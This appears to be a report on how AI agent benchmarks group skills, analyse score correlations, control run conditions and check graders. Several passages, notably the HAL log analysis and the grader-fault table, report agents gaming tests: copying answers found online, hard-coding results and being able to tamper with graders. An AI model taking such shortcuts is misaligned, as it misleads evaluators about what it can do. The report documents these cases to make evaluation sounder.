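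Zhou and colleagues set two conditions for a benchmark meant to measure an ability. Its questions should place substantial and varied demands on that ability, with a mean level of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. They should also demand little of anything else, with a mean below 2 on every unrelated scale. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical calculation, but its demands were high and varied enough only on the attention and scanning scale. These cut-offs are debatable, because a benchmark made entirely of level 4 logic puzzles would test logic but fail for lack of variety.

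Across the 15 models in the study, how much a model knew depended mostly on its size. Models trained to reason at length before answering were better at logic and quantities, as expected, but also at picking out relevant information and modelling other minds.

### How well the scales predict success

If the scales capture what makes questions hard, they should predict which new questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training a separate random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, for each model. Its only inputs were each question's 18 levels and unguessability value.

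They measured the predictor's accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The table compares the full set of scales with simpler alternatives by their average AUROC over the 15 models, with better models weighted more heavily.

| Information given to the predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
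|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 scales and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One overall difficulty rating by GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Six kinds of work, such as summarising | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The full set did best throughout. On familiar tasks it matched a language model that Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned on the text of the questions. Fine-tuning took 300 hours on a graphics processor, while the forest took four seconds on a laptop chip. The full set did slightly better than the fine-tuned model on new tasks and led by more on new benchmarks. Its probabilities were also close to actual success rates, differing by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

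The bottom row is the most direct evidence against grouping by kind of work, because those labels were barely better than guessing on new benchmarks. But there were only six broad categories, and a finer list of fields might do better. The single difficulty rating predicted better than the labels. GPT-4o was asked to rate how hard each question was from 1 to 5, and its ratings came within 0.05 of the full set on new benchmarks. Much of ADeLe's predictive power may therefore come from knowing that a question is hard, and less of it from knowing why. Finding out what a model lacks still requires the separate scales.

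There is little evidence for agents. ADeLe contains text questions with definite answers, and the models answered them without tools. Agent tasks take many steps, which would raise their level on ADeLe's volume scale, but they also require recovering from errors and keeping track of a changing environment, for which ADeLe has no dedicated scale. In a 2025 preprint of their paper, Zhou and colleagues reported that predictions on new benchmarks worsened most for reasoning models, whose AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) has since used the same demand levels to estimate the risk of a wrong answer before a model responds.

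### Letting a model name the skills

ADeLe uses 18 scales chosen in advance. An alternative is to have a language model describe the skills each question needs in its own words and then merge similar descriptions. This can reveal much narrower skills than a general list would include.

*Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (Moayeri et al., 2024) labels about 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks with skills extracted from written rationales, which explain how to solve each question. All the questions that share a skill form a "skill slice", which can span benchmarks because many skills appear in more than one. There are hundreds of slices, and one question can belong to several.

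Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were within 0.4% of one another in overall accuracy, but they differed much more on some slices. Gemini was on average 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass, and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law.

With hundreds of slices, some large gaps between models will be due to chance. Suppose two equally good models each answer 80% of questions correctly and a slice has 30 questions. If their errors are independent, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about 10 points, so roughly 15 out of 300 such slices would show a gap of more than 20 points. To check their findings, Moayeri and colleagues sent each held-out question to the model with the best record on the skills it required, and accuracy rose by 3%. This suggests the differences between models were at least partly real, though the gain was far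 smaller than the most striking gaps.

*EvalTree* (2025) arranges skills in a tree so evaluators can look for weaknesses at any level of detail. A language model first writes a short description of the capability that each question tests. A second model converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar descriptions close together. A clustering program then repeatedly divides the questions into smaller groups, down to single questions. Finally, a language model names each group by summarising the descriptions of the groups below it.

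Once the tree exists, the evaluator calculates a model's score at every branch. A model with an ordinary score for algebra might, for example, be weak at inequalities and weaker still at inequalities with absolute values. With a flat list, the evaluator would have to choose one of these levels of detail before seeing any scores.

Neither method measures how much of a skill a question needs. Comparing two models on the same slice is fair because both answer the same questions. But a model's scores on two slices may differ because one has harder questions, such as constitutional law compared with molar mass. Comparing fields has the same problem.

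### Checking the groups

Whatever the scheme, many tasks need several skills. If an agent fails Mei Davis's request, it may have misread the policy or got the subtraction wrong, and evaluators can't tell which from the grade alone. They should label every skill that a task needs, with levels if possible, and recalculate each group's score using only the tasks that demand more of the group's named skill than of any other. If the score changes a lot, other skills were affecting it. This check can exclude many tasks; for Llama's knowledge of natural science, it left 3,785 of the 16,108 questions in ADeLe.

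Labels that name the topic instead of the ability are harder to notice because they sound right. "Medical calculation" is a sensible description of MedCalcBench, even though the difficulty lies mostly in finding the relevant details in a long patient record. A demand profile exposes such cases, and the two conditions that Zhou and colleagues set are a reasonable first test. An evaluator without rubrics can change the topic of a few tasks in the group but keep the steps the same, for example by replacing the patient record with an insurance file. If agents do about as well as before, the tasks were not measuring the topic.

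Annotators may also disagree about the labels. Zhou and colleagues had five people rate 900 items, 50 for each scale, with three ratings per item. They measured agreement as 1 minus the ratio of the ratings' variance to the variance of random ratings. On a six-level scale the random variance is about 2.9, so ratings of 2, 3 and 3, with a variance of 0.33, score 0.89. Agreement among the raters averaged 0.83, and 0.7 usually counts as good. The raters then discussed their larger disagreements and settled on a common answer. GPT-4o's agreement with that answer averaged 0.86.

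These figures are encouraging but probably overstate how consistently the scales can be applied. All five people had co-written the paper, so they knew the scales unusually well. Many items were also easy to agree on because they made no demand on the ability being rated. For modelling other minds, the people and GPT-4o both chose level 0 for more than half the sample. Evaluators should therefore use annotators who did not design the scheme, and report agreement separately for items that at least one annotator rated above 0.

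The labelling is also worth repeating with a second model. DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the people was 0.83, almost as high as GPT-4o's, and its labels predicted success about equally well. The much smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 0.74 and reached only 0.54 on knowledge of formal sciences. When a model invents the labels, their wording will differ between attempts, so the evaluator should compare the groups by counting how many pairs of tasks grouped together the first time are grouped together again.

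Finally, a detailed scheme can leave too few tasks in each group. GDPval's published subset has five tasks per occupation, so each is worth 20 points of an occupation's score. GDPWorks has just over two per occupation. Even ADeLe has only about 300 questions for its curve on modelling other minds, and Zhou and colleagues advise caution about that curve. An evaluator can check whether a group is large enough by removing each task in turn and recalculating the scores. If removing one task changes which agent leads, the group is too small to rank those agents. The evaluator can then add tasks or merge groups. For example, combining GDPval's occupations into its nine sectors gives about 24 published tasks per group.

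## Deriving skill groups from the results

An evaluator who already has results can look at which suites the same agents do well on, instead of labelling the tasks. If agents that fix software bugs well usually also do well at command-line work, but not especially well at web research, bug fixing and command-line work probably depend on a common skill.

The results form a table with a row for each agent and a column for each suite. Most methods for finding skill groups begin by measuring how similar the columns are.

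### Correlations between suites

A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely agents' results on two suites rise and fall together. The Pearson correlation is calculated from the scores, while the Spearman correlation uses only the agents' ranks. The Spearman correlation suits benchmarks because scores bunch up near the maximum. If five agents finish in the same order on both suites, the Spearman correlation between the suites is 1. If two agents with adjacent ranks swap places on one suite, it falls to 0.9.

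Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated Spearman correlations between 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. It also sorted the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (In its notes on method, Epoch swaps these two figures and counts 15 benchmarks, but only the order given here fits its conclusion that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.) A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a maths benchmark almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding benchmark.

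### Principal components of four suites

Suppose an evaluator has two coding suites and two maths suites, and their correlations equal Epoch's medians:

| | Coding A | Coding B | Maths A | Maths B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding A | 1 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Coding B | 0.79 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Maths A | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Maths B | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 1 |

Principal component analysis condenses such a table into a few weighted sums. The evaluator first rescales each suite's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the four suites have a total variance of 4. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most between agents. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise scaling up the weights would increase the variance without limit. The second component is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the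 first, and so on. The variance of a component is called its eigenvalue.

In this example the first component gives every suite a weight of 0.5. The 16 numbers in the table sum to 12.6, and the component's variance is a quarter of that, or 3.15. The next component gives the coding suites weights of 0.5 and the maths suites weights of −0.5. The eight correlations of 0.68 are now subtracted, so the variance is only 0.43.

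| Component | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| All four suites together | 3.15 | 79% |
| Coding minus maths | 0.43 | 11% |
| Coding A minus Coding B | 0.21 | 5% |
| Maths A minus Maths B | 0.21 | 5% |

One number per agent thus accounts for 79% of the variance, even though the example was designed with two groups. The contrast between coding and maths accounts for 11%.

### How many components to keep

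Under Kaiser's rule, the evaluator keeps components with an eigenvalue above 1, which carry more variance than a single suite. In parallel analysis, the evaluator generates random tables of the same size and keeps the components that are larger than their random counterparts. Both rules would discard the contrast between coding and maths. The eigenvalues add up to 4 and the general component takes 3.15, which leaves 0.85 for all the others, too little for any of them to pass either test. Both rules are good at rejecting noise but can miss real groups when the general component is strong.

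Another option is to hide some of the scores, predict them using different numbers of components, and keep the number that gives the smallest error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) did this in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* with public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, and found that two components predicted the hidden scores best.

### Factors, rotation and names

Factor analysis separates what suites have in common from what is specific to each one, including chance. Latent-ability models, some with four axes, build on the same idea. In the example, the correlations fit a simple model in which 68% of the variance on each suite comes from a general ability, 11% from an ability shared only with the other suite in its group, and 21% from the suite itself. The general component's share is higher, at 79%, because components also include some of the variance that belongs to groups and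 single suites.

The choice of method can change how models rank. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) analysed 60 language models on 44 tasks with both methods. The model rankings on corresponding components and factors correlated at only 0.49 to 0.73.

A suite's loading on a factor measures how strongly its scores depend on that factor. When the factors are uncorrelated, the square of the loading is the share of the suite's variance that the factor explains. But several sets of loadings can fit the same results equally well. The four suites could reflect a general ability plus a contrast between coding and maths, or a coding skill and a maths skill that have a correlation of 0.86 (0.68 divided by 0.79). Analysts usually "rotate" the factors, choosing a version in which each suite depends mainly on one factor, because such factors are easier to name. Varimax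 rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, while oblimin rotation lets them correlate.

To name a factor, the analyst looks at the suites with the highest loadings and decides what they share. Maimon and colleagues had two language models propose names for their eight factors. Some names are well supported, such as "long-document comprehension", whose factor has loadings of 0.79 or more on eight tasks that all involve reading or summarising text. The name "social and ethical judgment" has much weaker support. That factor's highest loading is 0.38, on a test of recognising toxic comments, where it explains only about 14% of the variance.

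### Clustering

Clustering puts each suite into a group directly. A simple distance between two suites is 1 minus their correlation. This distance is 0.21 within the example's groups and 0.32 between them. Hierarchical clustering joins the closest suites first, so it would join the coding suites to each other and the maths suites to each other before merging everything, which recovers the two groups that Kaiser's rule discards.

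Clustering produces groups even from noise. A common check is the silhouette score, which compares a suite's average distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. Here it is (0.32 − 0.21) / 0.32, or 0.34. A score of 1 means the groups are perfectly separate, and 0 means a suite fits either group equally well.

*a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks*, an informal experiment with Epoch's data, sorted 27 benchmarks using three clustering methods. Four clusters gave the best silhouette score. One contained software engineering, command-line tasks, professional work and chess puzzles, which the author guesses all need multi-step reasoning. Another grouped a game of guessing where a photograph was taken with hard science and maths questions, which the author concedes might be noise. The least coherent cluster mixed visual puzzles, research maths and long programming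 tasks, which had little in common except being recent and hard. People can easily think of a shared skill for almost any group after seeing it, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the group is real.

### From language models to agents

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) published one of the first factor analyses of language models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They used results for 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of language tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, respectively.

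Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor but lower on the factor for predicting ordinary text. Some tasks had unexpected loadings. For example, a test for social bias loaded strongly on reasoning, while two tests of deduction loaded on it only weakly. The statistical fit was poor, as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few models. However, a Bayesian analysis, which copes better with small samples, produced similar groups.

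Later studies found different numbers of factors. Maimon and colleagues kept eight. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and parallel analysis retained a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. The studies used different tasks, models and rules for keeping factors, so their disagreement doesn't show that any of them made a mistake. The number of skills depends partly on the analysis.

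In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained about half the variance and had positive weights on every benchmark listed. The second component was harder to interpret until a colleague pointed out that it described Claude models. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. It had large positive weights on simulated office work, operating a computer and the factory-building game Factorio, and large negative weights on video, visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which looked like skill at agentic tasks combined with weakness in vision and maths.

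The component was only borderline in parallel analysis, but Epoch AI thinks it reflects Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. If so, it results from one company's priorities as much as from a natural division between skills, and it could disappear if Anthropic put the same effort into maths.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found something similar with different data. Four of the five models at one end of their second component were Claude models, and GPT-5.4 was near the other end. But the benchmarks were split differently, with coding and reading long texts on the Claude side and competition maths and agentic web search on the other. An evaluator using these two analyses to define an "agentic" skill would get conflicting answers.

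Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on agents in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, including some question sets they had adapted so that agents could use tools. Each model ran in both Terminus-2, a scaffold shared by all the models, and a scaffold made by its own developer, such as Claude Code. In the Terminus-2 results alone, the first component explained 73.7% of the variance.

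Including all 16 combinations of model and scaffold reduced the first component's share to 67.1%, and a second component appeared with 10.1%. This second component separated the eight combinations that used Terminus-2 from the eight that used a developer's own scaffold, with no overlap. Someone who had mixed scaffolds without recording them could easily have labelled it a skill.

Individual tasks looked far more varied than whole benchmarks. Across 5,896 tasks, the first component explained only 32% of the variance. Shi and colleagues conclude that averaging tasks into benchmark scores hides independent dimensions. They may be right, but averaging also removes random variation, and each combination had only three runs per task, so some of the remaining 68% must be due to chance.

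### Why derived groups can mislead

Correlations based on a small number of models are unreliable. Some pairs of benchmarks in Epoch's data may share as few as five models. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.64 between two tests of agents' safety, AgentHarm and R-Judge, among seven models, which suggested a trade-off between the two. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

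Models from the same family are not independent evidence. OpenAI and Cohere made 17 of the 29 models that Burnell and colleagues analysed. On the reasoning factor, two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT davinci scored 3.58 and 3.11, while no other model scored above 1.04. The factor may therefore reflect traits specific to those two models as well as general reasoning. The analysis by Shi and colleagues has a similar problem, since its 16 rows of data cover only eight different models.

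Most tables also have gaps, because nobody runs every model on every suite. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had scores for 23.3% of their cells. The first version of the clustering experiment filled gaps with average scores, and the benchmarks grouped by release date because those of the same age had been run on the same models. Epoch filled its gaps using each model's five nearest neighbours, which is more sensible but can make models look more alike than they are.

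Using only complete parts of the table avoids filling in missing scores but leaves very little data. One complete block in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table has 13 benchmarks and six models. Two components explain 96% of its variance, but with only six models there can be at most five components, however many benchmarks are included.

Including models that vary widely in age or size inflates the correlations between suites. Suppose scores on two suites are uncorrelated among models of the same age, but newer models do better on both. If age explains 70% of the variance on each suite, the correlation across all models will be about 0.7. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that release date explained 47% to 72% of the variance on five benchmarks. Removing this trend reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. That is still a large common component,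 but its size doesn't establish whether it reflects general intelligence.

Model size has the same effect. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that factors extracted from benchmark scores are often just proxies for model size, and proposes a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores. This statistical model predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods based on scaling laws, which extract components without allowing for measurement error.

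Finally, the structure can change with the models included. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 on. He suggests that models are becoming more specialised. He acknowledges that four models are far too few to confirm this, and the first component's share stayed above 90% when he added models one by one without dropping the old ones.

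### Testing whether the groups are stable

The basic test is to leave out some of the data, repeat the analysis and compare the loadings. A common measure is Tucker's congruence coefficient, the cosine of the angle between two lists of loadings. If four loadings change from 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the coefficient is 0.99 and the angle is 8 degrees.

Maimon and colleagues' skill groups are stable when models or tasks are removed, but they depend on the number of factors extracted. In five trials that each removed a random 30% of the models, the factors moved by less than 14 degrees. Removing a single task moved them by at most 2.4 degrees. When the researchers extracted six or seven factors instead of eight, some skills merged or vanished, and the angles rose to between 43 and 60 degrees.

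*AGC-Bench* (2026), a creativity benchmark, applied more demanding checks. It repeated its analysis on 500 random selections of 60 of its 83 models, dropped a whole domain of tasks, and statistically removed the influence of reasoning ability. A single factor remained each time.

Random selections usually keep the same mix of developers and can miss a component like "Claudiness", so the evaluator should also leave out each developer in turn. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the first component changed when Meta's models were missing. Repeating that analysis with ranks instead of scores reduced the component's share from 48.7% to 40.8%, and parallel analysis then kept no factors. It is also worth removing the effects of release date and size, and using one scaffold throughout.

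A suite can also look distinctive because its scores are noisy. Shi and colleagues selected 12 benchmarks whose pairwise rank correlations were all below 0.7, and suggest that these capture most of the independent information in all 54. But three of the 12 had ten tasks or fewer in their study, and CodePDE, the first selected, had only five. To check for noise, an evaluator can split a suite's tasks into random halves and correlate the agents' scores on them. If that correlation is low, a low correlation with another suite is weak evidence that the two suites test different skills.

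### When to set the groups in advance

With only a dozen agents, or agents from only two or three developers, derived groups are too unstable to use in a published score. Groups set in advance are also better for tracking progress, because they stay the same when new agents are added.

It is also better when the purpose of the evaluation already determines what to measure. Suppose cybersecurity results have a correlation of 0.95 with general coding results. A factor analysis would probably merge the two, but a safety evaluation still needs separate scores for them, because the correlation describes only the agents tested, and a developer could train the next one specifically to find vulnerabilities. Correlations also ignore how high the scores are. Two suites can rank agents identically even if the best agent passes 90% of the tasks on one and 10% on the other.

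Derived groups are most useful for checking an existing scheme. If suites in the same category correlate no more strongly than suites in different categories, separate category scores add little to the ranking of current agents. For Epoch's categories, the correlations are 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them. If one suite consistently correlates better with another category than with its own, the evaluator should reread its tasks and look at some failed runs before moving it. The label may be wrong, but the cause may also be a different scaffold, a few noisy tasks, or one developer's training.

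## Running the agents and checking their successes

An agent's score depends on both its ability and the conditions of the run. On SkillsBench, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in one scaffold than in another. To compare two scores, readers need to know how the evaluators ran the agents and whether anyone checked the successes, because agents sometimes pass tasks without doing the work.

### Conditions to fix or report

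METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, the "dev set". It uses them to choose a scaffold, either its own or a commercial one such as Claude Code or Codex, and to remove causes of spurious failure. This work, called elicitation, uses prompts, tools and budget to bring out what a model can do. METR then runs the agent on a separate, larger test set. The separation matters because an evaluator who adjusts a prompt until the agent passes particular tasks partly fits the agent to them, so its score on them will be too high.

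METR runs each task six times, with limits on time and tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. It then checks whether the model had enough tokens. A run that hits the token limit normally counts as a failure, so a low limit can make a capable agent look weak. Evaluators should publish the token limit and the share of failures that reached it.

Developers should also explain how they combine repeated runs, since results vary by chance. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of passing a task on each attempt. Its average score over six attempts will be about 30%, but it has an 88% chance of passing at least once. A developer who counts the best of six attempts will report a far higher score than one who averages them, for the same agent and tasks.

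A model's name may not identify what the evaluators tested. Companies that host models sometimes replace one version with another under the same name, and some serve compressed copies that may perform worse. Evaluators should therefore report the provider, the date, the exact settings and the tools the agent had. Web access is especially important to report because the answers to many tests are online.

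### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), ran nine models on nine suites under recorded conditions. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each. HAL's software logged every model call and its price, and it shortened an evaluation from weeks to hours by spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines. Such comparisons had been rare, as only two of the nine suites had previously been used to test four or more of these models in the same scaffold.

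| Field | Suite | Work | Scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | Online Mind2Web | Using live websites | Browser-Use, SeeAct |
| Web navigation | AssistantBench | Errands that span several websites | Browser-Use |
| Web navigation | GAIA | Questions that need search and reasoning | Open Deep Research |
| Science | CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing the results of papers | CORE-Agent, generalist |
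| Science | ScienceAgentBench | Analysing and plotting data | Self-Debug |
| Science | SciCode | Programming scientific algorithms | SciCode Tool Calling |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing problems in public code | SWE-Agent, generalist |
| Software | USACO | Competitive programming | USACO Episodic + Semantic |
| Customer service | τ-bench airline | Changing and cancelling bookings | Generalist |

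Most of these scaffolds were built for one suite. Kapoor and colleagues also wrote a generalist scaffold, which uses the same prompts and tools on every suite, and compared it with the specialised ones. CORE-Agent beat the generalist in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, and SWE-Agent beat it in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. The generalist was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons.

On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so an evaluator who used only one of the two would have unknowingly favoured one company. Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577 to run and GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, yet their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues cite this as an effect of scaffolds, but the two agents also use different models, so the scaffold may explain only part of the ninefold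 gap in cost.

Spending more often didn't improve accuracy. For each suite, Kapoor and colleagues identified the agents that gave the best accuracy for their cost, a set known as the Pareto frontier. The most expensive model was in this set on only one of the nine suites. Gemini 2.0 Flash was in it on seven, though a very cheap model can be in the set with only modest accuracy. Evaluators should record tokens as well as dollars because prices change quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release.

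The best-known result concerns reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Kapoor and colleagues compared the high setting with low or off in 36 cases, each with one model in one scaffold on one suite. Their abstract reports that more effort reduced accuracy in most cases, but the detailed results support only the weaker claim that accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of the 36. If effort had no effect and ties never occurred, 21 or more cases would show lower accuracy about a fifth of the time. HAL therefore shows that more effort did not reliably improve accuracy, but it is weak evidence that more effort reduced it. The "high" setting was also modest for the Claude models, at 4,096 tokens of reasoning, or roughly 3,000 words.

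### What the logs contained

An accuracy score does not show how an agent passed or why it failed. Kapoor and colleagues analysed 1,634 runs from AssistantBench, SciCode and CORE-Bench with Docent, a tool that uses language models to search run records for specified behaviour. They looked for violated instructions, failed tool calls, recovery from errors, attempts to check an answer, obstacles in the environment, and shortcuts. People then examined a sample of the runs Docent flagged.

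Some successes were false. In eight cases on AssistantBench, the agent found the official answer online, either in the published dataset or in a paper. To pass the tests on CORE-Bench and SciCode, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code instead of computing them.

Some failures were doubtful too. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The obstacle did not necessarily cause the failure, but a score that ignores such obstacles can count faults in the test environment against the model. On AssistantBench, agents were supposed to return nothing if they could not find an answer, but the instructions in its scaffold were to return an answer labelled as incomplete. Some models followed the scaffold's instructions by explaining why they had no answer, and the explanation was graded as a wrong answer.

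Kapoor and colleagues also found from the logs that one scaffold supplied with τ-bench included test tasks among the worked examples it gave the agent to imitate. They discovered this only after paying for the runs that used the scaffold, and excluded them all. Keeping practice tasks separate from test tasks would have prevented the problem.

Failures with the same grade can also have different consequences. An agent that gives up and an agent that books a flight with the wrong credit card both score 0. Evaluators who want to know whether an agent is safe to use have to count harmful actions separately.

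In the logs, agents that checked their answers were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the suite, and those that corrected an error midway were 1.5 to 4 times as likely. This doesn't establish that a scaffold should force agents to check their work, because agents may have more opportunity to check and correct their work on easier tasks.

### Effort and cost in 2026

HAL tested models released by September 2025. Effort makes a large difference to newer models, at least on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, while the average cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. The gap between low and maximum effort is 29 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 20 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, and both gaps grew when Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 of the index with version 5.

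These results do not contradict HAL's, because Artificial Analysis tested settings up to the highest available, used newer models and chose different tasks. They also show that a model's name alone can be misleading. At low effort, Opus 5.5 scores one point less than the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort.

Agents run at the same effort setting can also differ in cost. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 beats GPT-6.1 Sol by 58 to 55, but Sol costs only $1.27 per task. A buyer who can spend about a dollar per task would have to choose between Opus with a score of 35 and, if they can afford another 29 cents, Sol with a score of 55. The fairest report gives scores at several cost levels, so that readers can compare agents within their own budget. If there is room for only one score, the report should include the effort setting and cost per task with it.

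### One scaffold for every suite

Anyone aggregating results across suites has to decide whether to use the same scaffold for all of them. Specialised scaffolds bring out more of what a model can do on each suite, but an average over nine suites may then combine scores from eight or nine different agents built on that model. A customer who buys one agent for many kinds of work needs to know how that agent performs on all of them.

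Bandel and colleagues designed their Exgentic study for this purpose. According to *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), they compared five agent designs and five models across six benchmarks. Each benchmark normally requires agents to connect to it in its own way, so Bandel and colleagues wrote adapters that translate between each agent and each benchmark. The agents could run in their original form, without being customised for any benchmark's tasks. Comparing designs and models in this way lets an evaluator separate three possible reasons for a good result: the model, the agent's design, and a lucky match between the two. In HAL, this was possible on only a few suites.

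*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* tested variants of a scaffold based on OpenAI's Codex, keeping each variant the same across environments. A small change to the prompt improved results in several environments without further training. If evaluators give one model the improved prompt and another the old one, the difference in scores will reflect the evaluators' prompt writing as well as the models' abilities.

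The scaffold does not always matter so much. The blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that METR underestimated agents by not testing them in Claude Code or Codex. The post retracted this point after a reader said that METR had run those tests and found no significant difference, which a METR researcher confirmed. The result is surprising, but METR's estimates for leading models are so uncertain that they could miss a moderate difference.

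*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reanalysed 30,859 runs from HAL and Harbor-Index to separate the variation due to models, tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks. Changing the scaffold could change the conclusions, and adding more tasks did not always make them more reliable. If two models swap places when the scaffold changes, running more tasks in the first scaffold only gives more evidence for the ranking in that scaffold.

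To compare models, an evaluator can run them all in one shared scaffold and again each in its developer's scaffold, as Shi and colleagues did, and report both results. To find out whether a model could be dangerous, the evaluator should use the strongest scaffold available for it.

### Faulty graders and impossible tasks

Even a carefully controlled run gives misleading scores if the grader is wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound test. Task validity requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity requires that the grader records a success if and only if the agent has solved the task.

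Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these conditions into specific checks. To ensure task validity, for example, the evaluator must clear everything left over from earlier runs, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, freeze the environment, and write a program that solves the task to prove it is possible. The checks for outcome validity depend on the kind of grader. If the grader searches for a phrase in the agent's answer, an agent must not be able to pass by listing every possible answer. If the grader inspects the final state of a database, it must accept every correct state and detect unwanted changes. If the grader is a language model, the evaluator must first measure how often the model agrees with people.

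Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven failed on task validity, seven on outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The researchers then measured some of the resulting errors and used the checklist to repair an eleventh benchmark, CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in websites.

| Benchmark | Fault | Error in percentage points |
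|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents could tamper with the tests that graded them | Up to 100 too high |
| τ-bench airline | An agent that did nothing passed the impossible tasks | 38 too high |
| CVE-Bench | The grader looked for traces of one kind of attack without checking that it had worked | 32.5 too high |
| KernelBench | Tests of graphics code used too narrow a range of inputs | 31 too high |
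| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites had changed since the tasks were written | 28 too low |
| WebArena | Loose matching of text and an unchecked language model as judge | 1.4 to 5.2 too high |

These figures measure different things. An agent could gain the 100 points on SWE-Lancer by exploiting the fault on every task, but nobody has shown that real agents did so. The 38 points on τ-bench are what an agent with no ability scores. The OSWorld figure comes from a real agent, but it equals the share of tasks that had broken (13 of 46), so it would be accurate only if the agent would have solved all 13 had they worked.

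τ-bench reasonably includes tasks in which a customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing a ticket that cannot be changed, and a good agent refuses. The correct final state for these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that never responds also passes them. It scores 38% on the airline tasks, more than GPT-4o scored in the original experiments. In retail, only about 6% of the tasks are impossible. Over both domains, this agent would pass about 26 of 165 tasks, for a micro-average of 16% and a macro-average of 22%. An evaluator can find this fault at almost no cost by running an agent that does nothing before testing any real ones.

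Small errors can also change rankings. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with an incorrect fix. Because the leading agents had similar scores, these errors put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard places in the wrong order.

A correct grader may also set a lower standard than people do. METR's *Notes* reports a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. These fixes count as successes under the benchmark's rule, but the rule leaves out much of what makes code acceptable. FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark by the company Cognition, instead grades whether a maintainer would accept the change.

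### Shortcuts

An agent takes a shortcut when it earns credit by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. METR counts it as cheating when an agent exploits bugs in the environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. An unusual but permitted solution is not cheating, so the instructions have to be clear about what is allowed.

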